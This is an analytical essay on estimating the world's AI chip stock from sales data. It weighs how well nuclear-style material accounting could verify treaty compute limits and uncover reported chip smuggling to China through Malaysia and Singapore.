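Small groups of chips would be harder to find than most nuclear plants. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually identify a site with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, if nobody is trying to hide it. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside. Their figure of 10,000 is based on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Even so, a limit of 16 chips would be far easier to apply inside declared data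 centres than outside them.

States could narrow the gap between declared and actual chips by starting the count at the factory. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, which is feasible because few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. The undeclared stock would then consist mainly of chips made before the agreement. Most AI chips have a useful life of only a few years, so that stock should matter less over time, although more efficient training methods would let a state do more with each old chip. The initial size of the gap depends on how many chips already exist and how many of them outsiders can trace to an owner.

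## The world chip stock estimated from sales data

No public register lists the world's AI chips, and the companies that sell them rarely disclose how many they sell, so researchers have to infer the world total, mostly from what customers paid. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, is probably the most complete public attempt. It combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. By its estimate, companies had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. A 1% error in that total is 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the highest cluster limit in the treaty proposals.

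### From revenue to chips

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power and reports its revenue from it every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data explains how that revenue becomes a number of chips. Analysts split it between chip models, using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and divide each part by an estimated average price:

chips = revenue × share earned by the model ÷ average price

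Revenue from Hopper chips (the H100 and the closely related H200) was about $126 billion through October 2025. That implies 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000. Outsiders do not know the true average, because large customers negotiate discounts and some buy whole servers. Assuming the wrong price causes a systematic error in the count, as a badly calibrated tank gauge does in measurements of nuclear material.

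Epoch AI uses different methods for other chips. Google pays the chip company Broadcom for Google's own processors, called TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending and divides it by a price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2, it relies on a company statement that 1.4 million had "landed". For Huawei, it compares outside analysts' estimates, which for 2025 production of one leading chip, the Ascend 910C, range from about 300,000 to 653,000.

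Epoch AI then uses a computer model to repeat the calculation many times with different plausible prices, revenues and product shares, and reports the median and a 90% interval. Most of these intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the median. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon estimates.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on sales-based estimates in October 2025, when he said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI halved the Blackwell figure because Huang was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Hopper figure was too high and its Blackwell figure too low, so its total was only 2% below Nvidia's adjusted total. If a Blackwell counts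 as about 2.5 H100s, the model's estimate was about 850,000 H100-equivalents too low.

The Hopper figure is also a weaker check than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), analysts found in January that a programming mistake had made some Nvidia prices too high. Correcting it pushed the Hopper count above what Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions and got almost the same count as before. Deferring to Nvidia's number was sensible, but that number can't independently confirm a model that was adjusted to fit it. Beedgen's alarm at Barnwell likewise disappeared once he assumed larger errors.

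Two other revisions changed the results more. In January Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of their number by only 5%, because it now thought that Google had switched to faster models sooner. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after considering Amazon's own figure. The earlier estimate had started from two large data centres and assumptions about their share of all Trainium2 chips.

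### The totals in late 2026

The first release, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. By April, the estimate for chips sold through the end of 2025 was about 20 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, which leaves about 16 million running. The other 4 million would have been in delivery or waiting for installation.

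In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *AI chips* overview, last updated in November, reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, double that of the second quarter's shipments. If world sales were 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and followed the 2.5-fold trend, another 16 or 17 million would have been sold by the end of September 2026. That would bring the total to around 36 million, though this is a rough extrapolation and not an Epoch AI estimate.

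### The spring 2026 balance

The allocation of AI chips to owners, published in spring 2026, covers sales through the end of 2025. It can be laid out like a nuclear plant's material accounts.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 77.7% |
| Chinese buyers, as one group | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Other | 3.36 million | 16.6% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

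Koopmanschap and Barten quote these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that Chinese companies held just over 5%. Both statements fit the table only if its figures measure computing power. The number of physical chips could be quite different, since one million H100-equivalents could be about 435,000 of Google's TPU v7 chips, 1.5 million Trainium2s or 3.8 million of the Siyuan 590s made by the Chinese company Cambricon.

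To divide Nvidia's sales among owners, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers. Epoch's *Methodology* for the ownership data lists several quarters in which "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of data-centre revenue. Nvidia did not name these providers, so Epoch took the phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta. It took each company's share from financial analysts and compared it with the company's capital spending. For example, if Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI building boom. This seemed unlikely, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%.

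The analysts also adjusted the five companies' shares until the sum agreed with Nvidia's remarks. For the quarter ending in January 2026, they lowered all five to reach a total of 53%. Epoch AI calls this "an exercise in reconciliation". Staff at a plutonium plant measure the closing inventory separately from the books, so a mismatch can reveal a loss. The analysts, however, adjusted the shares to match the total, so the agreement between them proves very little.

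A newer database provides some independent evidence by using customs records to estimate where chips are. Epoch AI reported in October that, by this estimate, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The Chinese share is nearly twice that in the ownership data, which also include Huawei's chips. The gap may be partly because the newer estimate is for a later date and partly because it counts chips by location rather than by owner.

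### Chips without a named owner

The 3.36 million H100-equivalents under "Other" are not missing, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists their likely owners: smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, projects backed by non-US governments, businesses that buy their own hardware, and scientific laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist clouds, had 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, CoreWeave alone could account for a quarter of the category. Koopmanschap and Barten still think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, so hidden sites remain possible.

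The chips under "Other" are not MUF, because nobody has tried to locate them. Analysts calculate the category by subtracting the named owners' chips from the estimated total, so the account always balances, however large its errors. If someone stole 10,000 chips from a warehouse after their sale, no figure in the table would change.

The remainder also includes the errors in the other rows. If the world total is right but the named companies own 5% less than the table shows, "Other" should be about 4.1 million, nearly 800,000 more than the published figure. The unexplained 59 kg at Tokai was also a remainder, so it included the errors in the plant's other figures.

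Even the 15.7 million are traced only in a limited sense. Most are estimated from a company's share of a supplier's revenue, and knowing who owns the chips does not establish where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an Epoch AI survey that concentrated on large sites had identified buildings holding 15% of the world total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips could be counted in the wrong row, because the seller recorded a buyer outside China. Epoch AI added a separate estimate for them on 30 April (*Changelog*, 2026).

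### One million counted twice

Two weeks earlier, on 15 April, Epoch AI had corrected a mistake in the ownership data. Analysts had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle but had not properly subtracted them from the remainder, so they were also counted under "Other". This inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The 3.36 million in the table agrees with the sales total, which suggests it is the corrected figure. If so, "Other" had been about 30% too large.

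Like a systematic error at a plutonium plant, the mistake shifted the whole total in one direction. Running the model thousands more times would not have exposed it, because every run would have contained the same mistake. The published intervals did not account for it for the same reason.

But the error came from the records, as if a plant had entered one can of plutonium in two accounts. Analysts can correct such an error almost completely once they find it, whereas recalibrating a tank usually leaves some bias. They could also find this one by comparing the two databases, since the chips assigned to owners should add up to the chips sold, and after the correction they did. The comparison would not catch a wrong Nvidia price, because the ownership data take their chip numbers from the sales data, so the same wrong number would appear in both and the totals would still agree.

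Shared errors also complicate comparisons between companies. Epoch AI points out that the intervals for two owners of Nvidia chips may overlap even when the owner with the smaller estimate is unlikely to have more chips than the other. If Nvidia sold more chips than the analysts think, both owners probably have more than estimated.

### How large a gap the estimate could hide

Suppose inspectors could find every AI chip in the world and measure their combined computing power without error. They could then subtract their result from the sales-based total to get a real MUF, and all its uncertainty would come from the sales-based estimate. Epoch AI does not make this calculation. The table below applies the formula for plutonium, E = 3.29 × sigma, to a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that the error follows a normal curve, that analysts know its size, and that inspectors accept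 a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Standard error of the total | Sigma | E | Chance of detecting 10,000 missing | Chance of detecting 1 million missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 3,000 | 10,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 200,000 | 660,000 | 5.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 1 million | 3.3 million | 5.1% | 26% |
| 11% | 2.2 million | 7.2 million | 5.0% | 12% |

Losing 10,000 H100-equivalents would barely change the chance of an alarm unless the error fell to about 0.015%, half the 0.03% that Rokkasho would need to detect the loss of 8 kg from its accounts. At a 1% error, E is about 31 significant quantities at Rokkasho, while for the chip stock it is 66 times the missing 10,000. For a stock of 36 million, E would be about 1.2 million at the same error.

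The 1% and 5% errors are only examples, but the 11% has some basis in published data. In April, Epoch AI estimated Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. If the errors are normally distributed, that interval is 3.29 standard errors wide, which makes the standard error about 11% of the estimate. E is also 3.29 standard errors, so the smallest shortfall in Google's TPUs that inspectors could expect to detect equals the width of the interval, 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The error for the whole world may well be smaller than 11%, since Nvidia's sales are better documented and independent errors partly cancel.

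Gaps in coverage would affect the total far more than an error of 0.015%. Epoch AI leaves out chips from smaller designers and from some large companies' own programmes, which it thinks make up less than 10% of the world's computing power. It does not subtract retired chips. The total also leaves out unsold stock. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so these chips alone equal 3.5% of the total.

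Sales data are still useful for cruder questions. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents and China's 1.12 million are so far apart that a 20% error in each would not change which is larger. But they could not show whether anyone had a secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### Production records, yield and scrap

Records from a few manufacturers could replace much of this guesswork. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

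Without those records, Epoch AI estimates what the chips it believes companies sold must have required, and compares the result with an estimate of world supply. A factory prints dozens of processors, called dies, on each disc of silicon, or wafer. Yield is the share that works. The number of wafers needed is

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Die yield for advanced processors is typically between 50 and 85%. A well-established packaging process yields 95 to 99%, and a packaging failure ruins both the die and the memory attached to it. An outsider who knew only that a factory had processed 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each could estimate the number of finished chips at anywhere from 28,500 to 50,500. A wafer count without yields would give a wider range than the revenue method does for Nvidia.

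Epoch AI assumes that a company sells a chip about ten weeks after the factory finishes the wafer and eight weeks after packaging begins. The balance therefore has to include unfinished chips, just as a nuclear plant's balance includes the solution in its tanks. Analysts infer the number of unfinished chips from the value of Nvidia's inventories.

Comparing memory supply with known use can reveal possible stockpiling. In the last quarter of 2024, the four American designers that Epoch AI tracks accounted for only 64% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory. That left $2.65 billion worth, at a time when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before new American export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them around 7 million stacks in December alone. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, those stacks would make up half to two-thirds of the remainder.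 Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 1.75 million of these chips.

The packaging figures for early 2025 were less informative. The best estimate was that the four designers used 99% of the supply, and in many runs of the model their estimated use exceeded what the world could package, which is the equivalent of a negative MUF. Analysts' figures also differ. Epoch AI estimates that Google used 81,000 packaging wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000, which may include chips that Broadcom made for other customers.

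Much of this uncertainty would disappear if inspectors could see the manufacturers' data. The factory has counts of the dies that passed testing, and the packaging company has counts of the dies it received and the finished chips it shipped. Inspectors could compare these numbers at each step and check them against the memory makers' deliveries. Once the finished chips have serial numbers, inspectors can begin item accounting.

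Scrap would remain a weak point. Suppose manufacturers deliver 10 million chips a year with one die in each, at a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%. They would reject about 4.4 million dies and 300,000 packaged chips. If 1% of the rejected dies were working ones falsely recorded as defective, 44,000 working dies could leave as waste. Inspectors could count and retest whole rejects, but if a factory crushes them first and records only their weight, the scrap becomes bulk material and inspectors again face measurement error.

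Production records would also contain little information about what happens to chips after delivery. Chip companies record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which Epoch AI says can be a server assembler rather than the company that will use it. If that customer or a later one resells the chips, their owner and country can change while the factory's count stays correct.

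## Chips smuggled to China

Smugglers have brought banned chips into China by reselling them after delivery. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, so smugglers buy them in other countries, often through a company that claims it will use them itself. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world stock and roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

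### Two estimates of the same flow

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips at both points.

For the first estimate, analysts added up publicly alleged cases of diversion and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

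Epoch AI then lowers the count, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and scales it up for undiscovered cases. A rough calculation, with three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others, gives 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of that is accurate and investigators have found a quarter of all diversion, the total is about 610,000. The full model gives a median of 530,000.

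The detection rate matters most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI bases its 25% estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows a range of 10% to 80%. The rough calculation would give 1.5 million at 10% and 190,000 at 80%.

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, some selling dozens of chips a month and others taking orders for 2,000. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the midpoints of these two ranges on a logarithmic scale gives about 118,000 chips, though a few very large dealers could push the total much higher. Epoch AI also adds chips that users import without a dealer. Its median for 2024 and 2025 combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

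To combine the two estimates, a computer repeatedly draws a value from each and takes a weighted average, with more weight on the diversion cases. This narrows the interval, which is justified only if the estimates' errors are largely independent. They may share some errors because, for example, the $1 billion worth of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025 may include servers from the Supermicro case.

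Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added an estimate for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher in H100-equivalents but only about 23% higher in physical chips, because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were powerful Blackwells. The three estimates agree within their wide intervals, but the two later ones borrow from the first, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The estimates also depend heavily on single cases. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

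### What a balance would have shown

A worldwide count could not reveal this smuggling, because it would include the chips that had been moved to China. Inspectors would have to count every chip outside China and subtract the total from estimated sales to buyers outside China. Even if the count were free of error, uncertainty in the estimated stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would limit how much smuggling they could detect. The table shows this limit for a 5% false-alarm rate.

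| Standard error of the stock | Chance of detecting 290,000 | Chance of detecting 660,000 | Chance of detecting 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 9% | 16% | 48% |
| 11% | 6% | 9% | 18% |

With a 1% error, Epoch AI's median estimate happens to equal E, but sales-based chip estimates are probably less accurate than that. With a 5% error, a balance would miss a loss of the median size five times out of six. The double-counting that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 was larger than the median, so a balance before then could have shown a loss of that size even if nobody had smuggled any chips.

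A balance of China's own computing power would not have shown whether chips were smuggled either. ChinaTalk added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad, and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague independently estimated the total from what Chinese AI models need and got nearly the same number. Without the smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's total would drop to 2.4 million, still well inside its interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

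### How investigators found the chips

The known cases came to light because particular people or companies left evidence. Dealers in China have to advertise to find customers, and selling the chips is not illegal there, so reporters could interview them and photograph their stock. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors noted that the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying.

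The Megaspeed discrepancy came from an item balance for a single company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is 37% of the company's imports, but only 0.25% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents if each chip counts as one. The missing chips could be in storage or at an unlisted site, so the gap does not prove diversion. Epoch AI estimates that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

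Searches of public records have turned up far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in Chinese university contracts, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. Together, at about $30,000 a chip, these amount to roughly 500 chips, about a thousandth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the amount of smuggling.

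In November 2026, the technology news site The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters could not verify this. If the allegation is true, this one network helped move more chips than all the cases in Epoch AI's April list combined, and the lower end of Epoch's interval would be hard to defend.

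### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs records offer another test, because the exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

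This is a shipper-receiver difference of $3.2 billion, but in the opposite direction from Tokai's 206 kg, because China recorded six times as much as Malaysia did. Smuggling would explain why the goods are missing from Malaysia's figures if the exporters hid the servers from Malaysian customs but the importers declared them in China.

Several innocent explanations are possible, but shipping time and price differences are too small to account for the gap. Goods that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would appear only in China's figures, but the gap equals about 20 months of the recorded imports, far more than could have been at sea. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, which adds a few per cent, and Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Even doubling Malaysia's figure would leave $2.6 billion unexplained.

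Origin rules are harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Import statistics commonly list goods by the country that made them, while export statistics list them by destination. If a company built a server in Malaysia and sold it through Singapore, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported that Supermicro's new factory in the Malaysian state of Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. At an assumed $200,000 per rack, just over three months of output at that rate would fill the gap. Many ordinary servers can be sold legally to China. The same origin rule also makes simple smuggling a less likely explanation, because China should list a server built in Taiwan as Taiwanese even if it passed through Malaysia, unless someone falsified its origin.

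Re-export rules could also matter, because countries often leave goods that only pass through a free trade zone out of their export statistics, whether or not the trade is legal. Smugglers have used this route. In June 2026 customs officers found 72 AI servers labelled "computer components" in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In October they found another 30, labelled as electronic components. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) says officials linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five attempted operations. These seizures show how servers could leave without appearing in the server figures, but they happened after the period of the trade gap, and the five cases together were worth around $25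 million.

The gap is a good reason to investigate, but the $3.2 billion may include Malaysian-made servers and legal transit trade as well as smuggled chips. If all of it were smuggled chips, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, or 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Adding that to the median would risk double counting, because the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips may have taken the same route.

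### What serial numbers would have changed

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had a server rack with 72 restricted Blackwell chips, which reporters had identified from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later the rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had traced the numbers to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The tracing was quick, but Gigabyte had shipped the rack in late 2025, about a year before anyone reported it in Shanghai. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that a Shanghai company had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. A lender needs to know exactly which equipment it can seize, so the loan record identified the rack, as a chip register would have.

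If every seller, buyer and customs office had recorded serial numbers at each transfer, inspectors could have asked the Malaysian customer to produce the rack or name its next owner, without waiting for a loan document. At Megaspeed, they would have had a list of the missing chips to search for. Malaysia could have matched the serial numbers in Chinese import records against its own exit permits to rule out servers that had left legally. That comparison would have needed China's cooperation, which the United States could not count on.

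Even Malaysia lacks the sellers' records of chip sales. TrendForce (2025) noted that Nvidia reports revenue by billing location, not by where the chips go. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) says that Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its buyers in the country and share its background checks on them.

Complete records can still be false. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to Outlook India, the alleged method was to buy the servers with false end-user documents, ship them to Malaysia or Singapore, and then re-export them. One shipment of 27 servers allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur before a buyer in China received it.

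With a serial-number register, a shell company could record those 27 servers as received and never report them leaving. The seller's deliveries would match the buyer's receipts, so the books would balance exactly. At a nuclear plant, the IAEA would call this "diversion into D".

A site visit would expose this quickly. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had left, an inspector who picked seven serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But inspectors have to check the serial numbers and return later to check again. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to see that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch AI lists the order among its smuggling cases.

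### How Nvidia and governments responded

In 2025 Nvidia said "there is no evidence of chip diversion", Tom's Hardware reported. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also argued that racks like the one later found in Shanghai were too large and heavy to smuggle easily. In November 2026, after the US government tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Gigabyte says it had the necessary export permits for the Shanghai rack and a signed promise from the customer not to divert it.

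Washington asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, but it does not require a licence to import them. It therefore controls which chips leave without having a full list of those that entered. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that in November 2026 the trade ministry began checking with customs whether imported chips had since been re-exported. The ministry also denied that it had cleared Megaspeed, three days after the minister said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation.

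Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes fraud. Its police have charged four people and four companies over alleged false claims about who would use servers bought from suppliers including Dell and Supermicro. The police are still investigating Megaspeed. The United States put Megaspeed and several related companies on its trade blacklist in late November. Gigabyte says the Malaysian customer that received the Shanghai rack was not among them.

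The new American rules also aim to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk estimated that China had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents of computing power, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate because US rules generally allowed renting when it published the estimate in April. An inspector checking serial numbers would not detect the renting, because every chip would be where the register listed it.
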